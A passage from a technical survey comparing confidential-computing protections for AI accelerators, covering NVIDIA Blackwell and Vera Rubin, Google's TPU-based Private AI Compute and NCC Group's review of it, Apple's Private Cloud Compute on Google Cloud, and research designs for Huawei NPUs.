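How well memory encryption protects against Rowhammer depends on the encryption method. With some methods, flipping one bit of ciphertext garbles a whole block after decryption, so an attacker could no longer choose which bit of a page-table entry to change. With others, it flips exactly one bit of the decrypted data, so the encryption would help little.

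### Direct connections without bounce buffers

Trusted I/O, which lets a GPU read and write a CVM's private memory directly, depends on two industry standards, TDISP and IDE. A CVM uses TDISP to check a device and admit it to the CVM's trusted execution environment (TEE). IDE encrypts the PCIe link and detects changes to the data. Both the CPU and the GPU must support these standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass IDE traffic through.

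Nertney and Mandakolathur present trusted I/O as an alternative to bounce buffers for Blackwell GPUs with suitable CPUs, firmware and drivers, but later in the same paper they describe it as a future feature. Gu and colleagues found that Blackwell still relied on bounce buffers as of driver 590, so a customer can't assume that a Blackwell server has trusted I/O.

Direct access would be faster because the CPU would no longer encrypt and copy every block. But Vulners' *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* reports several flaws in the IDE standard that a local attacker might exploit. Because these flaws are in the specification, they can affect every product that follows it, unlike a bug in NVIDIA's bounce-buffer software, which affects only NVIDIA.

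### The missing CPU in Grace Blackwell systems

Many of the largest AI installations use racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs paired with Grace, NVIDIA's own Arm-based CPU, instead of Intel or AMD processors. A confidential GPU needs a CVM, so protection in these racks depends on whether Grace can run one.

NVIDIA's sources conflict on whether chips with its Grace CPU support confidential computing. NVIDIA's comparison of Grace with its successor, Vera, lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. But in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether the lack of support in a small Grace Blackwell chip extended to the full-size GB200, and was told that it was specific to the small chip.

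The comparison is probably more reliable, because it is a published specification and *Supported Platforms* doesn't list the GB200 either. If the comparison is right, a large share of Blackwell GPUs run in machines where the customer can't use confidential mode as NVIDIA describes it, even though the GPUs have the necessary hardware.

### Vera Rubin and protection for a whole rack

Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Its main product, the NVL72, joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA describes the whole rack as one TEE. The company lists TDISP and IDE for PCIe devices, encrypted NVLink between GPUs, and encryption on NVLink-C2C, the direct CPU-GPU link. A model too large for eight GPUs could therefore run inside one TEE.

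Customers can check the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference values from NVIDIA. On earlier systems, Intel or AMD provides the CPU's evidence and NVIDIA provides the GPU's. This separation let Chuang and colleagues combine a forged CPU quote with a genuine GPU report from another computer. NVIDIA now makes both chips and could tie the two reports together, but it doesn't say in its description whether it does.

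The description is also unclear about protection for the CPU's memory. Vera supports up to 1.5 TB on removable modules, and programs can use this memory and the GPU's own as a single pool, for example to hold the KV cache. Prompts may therefore move from the sealed GPU package to modules that a technician can unplug. In its overview of confidential computing, NVIDIA promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states" but doesn't say how.

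A shared pool could also bring back the page-migration leaks that Nazaraliyev and colleagues found on the GH200. Giving the whole rack to one customer would keep other customers' spy programs off it, but wouldn't separate that customer's own programs from one another.

### Confidential Bare Metal

NVIDIA also offers confidential computing without a virtual machine. It launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). A developer can run a model on a dedicated server that belongs to a cloud company or another business, while hardware isolation and attestation protect the model and data.

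The three forms differ in whom the customer still has to trust. NVIDIA's documentation sets out the boundaries:

| Form | What the customer controls | Who or what stays trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | The host and all its software | The customer's own host software and administrators |
| CVM | The virtual machine and its programs | The software inside the CVM, with the required deployment controls in place |
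| Confidential containers | The container's programs | The software in the protected pod, with separate cluster management and an enforced workload policy |

Bare metal suits an AI developer that trusts its own staff more than it trusts the data centre's owner. It removes the barrier between the host and the model, because the host's operating system is trusted. A rogue administrator at the AI company, or an intruder with an administrator's password, faces one fewer obstacle than with a CVM. The developer could restrict its administrators, but would have to build those restrictions itself.

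### Google's hardened TPU platform

Private AI Compute is a Google service that runs Gemini models on sensitive data from users' phones, such as messages and screen contents. Most of its servers use CVMs on AMD processors. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the models themselves run on a hardened TPU platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". The platform starts with Trillium, Google's sixth generation of TPU.

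According to Google, nobody can open a shell (a command line for running arbitrary programs) on these machines, and administrators can't access the workload, even in an emergency. The machines run only software that passes attestation. Google also uses memory encryption and IOMMU protections against physical theft of data, but doesn't specify whether the encryption covers the TPU's own memory or only the server's.

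A typical hardware TEE is designed for a hostile host, so the processor blocks the host's reads regardless of what software the host runs. Google's platform relies more on the host running the right software, with the usual means of access removed. Google's description does not make clear what hardware barrier would keep an attacker out of the TPU's memory if they exploited a bug to run code on the host.

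NVIDIA and Google also handle attestation differently. With a confidential NVIDIA GPU, the customer can check a report signed by the chip. In Private AI Compute, the phone checks only that the first server controls a key that Google gives to approved machines. That server checks the next one, and so on to the TPU. Google's systems compare the evidence with Google's reference values.

Google's design makes it hard for one dishonest employee to read a user's data, because several systems with separate controls would have to fail. It doesn't protect users from Google as a whole. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an assessment written for the security company NCC Group, explains how Google could get the data. Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network, could issue false authorisation to an altered server, which would then copy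 the data elsewhere.

They consider some such power unavoidable, because a chip's designer could always build in a hidden way to extract data. NVIDIA could do this too. But with a rented NVIDIA GPU, the chip's designer and the machine's operator are usually different companies, and in a well-configured system the operator can't read the data without finding a flaw. In Private AI Compute, Google designs the chip, operates the machines and checks the attestation.

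Google publishes digests (short fingerprints) of the service's programs in a public log. A digest lets outsiders confirm that two copies of a program are identical but doesn't reveal what the program does. Google plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers, which would reduce the need to rely on Google's own account of the checks.

The platform is part of Google's own service, and Google does not present it as a setting that customers renting TPUs can turn on.

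### What NCC Group reviewed

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). They divided the time like this:

| Work | Person-days | Did it cover the TPU platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 | Yes, as part of the design |
| Encryption and attestation between servers | 20 | Only the connection to the model server |
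| The first server, the relay that hides users' addresses, the software log, crash dumps and outgoing data | 44 | Only the model server's crash settings and limits on outgoing data |
| Public summary | 15 | No new testing |

The consultants examined the TPU platform's design but do not report trying to read its memory, load altered firmware or use a debug port. The review also excluded the AMD platform that protects the other servers, the phone apps, and the internals of ALTS, Google's protocol for encrypting traffic between its servers. The review is therefore reasonable evidence for the design of the service but much weaker evidence that the TPU is isolated.

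In reviewing debugging features, Anderson and colleagues looked most closely at crash dumps. Google had turned off ordinary memory dumps in the three programs that it says handle user data. It crashed all three on purpose while the consultants watched over a shared screen, and no dump appeared. But two settings on the model server enabled a remote form of dump, which Google said collects information about the crash but not the contents of memory.

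Developers could also see a crashed program's error output, which would leak user data if the program wrote any there. Google replied that its systems remove variable text from log messages wherever user data is in use, and that automated tests check the removal for bugs. The consultants had to rely on Google's tools and explanations for much of this. By contrast, the auditors of WhatsApp's service could test attacks on working machines.

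The consultants also found that the service didn't pad its messages, so an observer could infer the length of a request and its answer from the encrypted traffic. The observer could also see when each inference happened. The consultants judged that this would not usually be exploitable by itself and suggested padding for especially sensitive uses. A separate timing weakness in the relay might reveal which user sent a request. Google replied that traffic from many users creates enough noise to make this difficult.

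### Apple's use of NVIDIA GPUs

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. The first servers used Apple's own chips. Apple left remote shells and interactive debugging out of their software and allowed only predefined logs and measurements to leave the servers. It also promised to publish the software image of every production release. A user's device sends data only to servers that prove they are running a published image.

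In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, on servers with Intel TDX and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA lists this among its customers' uses of confidential computing.

The move changes what Apple can promise. Apple designed the processors in its original servers and wrote the software that starts them. On the new machines, Intel provides the CPU's isolation, NVIDIA provides the GPU's, and Google employees have physical access. NVIDIA's GPU firmware and CUDA driver are closed source, so researchers who inspect Apple's software can't read all the code that handles a prompt.

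To enforce Apple's rule against debugging, a device, or a server the device trusts, would have to reject GPUs in CC-DevTools mode during attestation, because that mode opens the performance counters regardless of what Apple's software allows. Apple's service also now depends on TDX, which exposes it to attacks like TEE.fail.

### The products side by side

The table rates how well vendors describe their protection against each kind of flaw. "Documented" means the vendor explains the mechanism, and "claimed without detail" means it states only that protection exists. "Not found" means the vendor's descriptions don't mention the protection, although the product may have it.

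| System | Reads through the CPU | Debug features | Side channels | Sideloaded code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200, one GPU per CVM | Documented | Documented | Counters documented; transfer timing not found | Documented |
| NVIDIA H100 and H200, protected PCIe | Documented, but NVLink is in plaintext | Claimed without detail | Not found | Documented |
| NVIDIA Blackwell with an Intel or AMD CPU | Documented | Documented | Counters documented; transfer timing not found | Documented |
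| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Claimed without detail | Not found | Not found | Claimed without detail |
| NVIDIA Confidential Bare Metal | Claimed without detail | Not found | Not found | Claimed without detail |
| Google's hardened TPU platform | Claimed without detail | Shell access and crash dumps documented; hardware counters not found | Not found | Server software documented; TPU firmware not found |

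Apple's servers on Google Cloud depend on the Blackwell row for the GPU's part of the protection.

These ratings measure how open vendors are about their protections, not how strong those protections are. NVIDIA's Hopper rates well partly because the company has had three years to write about it. Vera Rubin may well be stronger than the H100, since it encrypts more links, but outsiders have less information to check it with. Independent tests are also uneven. Gu and colleagues scanned the registers of a real H100, while NCC Group studied only the design of the TPU platform.

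The side-channel column has the most gaps. A vendor can completely block a memory read or disable a port, often with little loss of speed. Padding answers uses extra resources for as long as the service runs, and the right amount depends on the customer's model and users. Vendors therefore tend to leave padding to whoever builds the service, but neither Meta's service nor Google's padded its answers when auditors reviewed the services.

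As of August 2025, NVIDIA did not support its Multi-Process Service in confidential mode, so programs from different customers couldn't run together on a confidential GPU in the way some of the Rowhammer attacks assumed. This is a small advantage over ordinary sharing, but NVIDIA might remove it by enabling the service later.

### Accelerators from other companies

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a virtual machine's memory on the CPU, but neither stops the host from reading the memory of an accelerator that has no protection of its own. Customers can miss this because AMD and Intel, which make the CPUs that run most CVMs, also sell AI accelerators. The same limit applies to Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia chips. A cloud company can offer confidential NVIDIA GPUs and still have no equivalent mode on the accelerators it designs.

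AMD's documentation of its GPU scheduler is useful evidence about sideloading, but it doesn't show that a hostile host can't read the GPU's memory. For any of these chips, a customer would need to know what blocks host access to memory, which debug settings the attestation report includes, and who holds the firmware signing keys.

The gap matters even to a developer that uses NVIDIA's confidential mode for part of its work. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* argues that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre that hold them. A thief needs only one copy. Anthropic's planned loader could check programs on chips that lack a confidential mode, but it couldn't stop the host from reading the chips' memory.

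### Designs that trust only the accelerator

All of NVIDIA's CVM-based products put a CPU inside the trusted area, so a flaw in the CPU's TEE can expose the data before it reaches the GPU. Ascend-CC and GuardAIn, two closely related research designs for Huawei's Ascend NPUs, try to remove the CPU from that area. They assume that the whole host is hostile, including its CPU, and don't need SEV-SNP or TDX.

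In Ascend-CC, the model's owner and the user encrypt the weights and data for the NPU. The host stores and forwards the ciphertext but never has the keys. The programs that run on the NPU are also encrypted. Before computing, the NPU cuts off the host's access to the memory it will use, then decrypts the data. Ascend-CC also attests to the model's sequence of tasks, so the host can't replace or reorder them.

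This approach would defeat attacks that rely on the CPU's TEE. Forging a TDX quote would not help an attacker if the customer never asked for one, and a tap on the server's main memory would record only data encrypted with keys that the CPU doesn't have. The sNPU and StrongBox designs, by contrast, still need trusted software on the CPU.

The drawback is that language-model servers use the CPU to turn text into tokens, group requests from different users and schedule the accelerator's work. If the CPU isn't trusted, each of these jobs has to move to the user's device or the accelerator, or run without access to the plaintext. Tokenization is easy to move to the user's device, which would also prevent the TDXRay attack. Tools that search the web or run code for an AI agent are much harder to move.

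A large part of the appeal of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) is that it handles all of this with ordinary software. However, its guest operating system, drivers and libraries must all be free of serious bugs. A design that trusts only the accelerator has far less code to check on the CPU, but the accelerator's firmware has to do more, including managing keys for several parties and verifying tasks. If that firmware is closed source, customers rely on less software than with a CVM but can't inspect it, whereas they can inspect part of the CVM's software.

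Neither approach hides the size and timing of each message from the host, even when the host only forwards ciphertext to an NPU.
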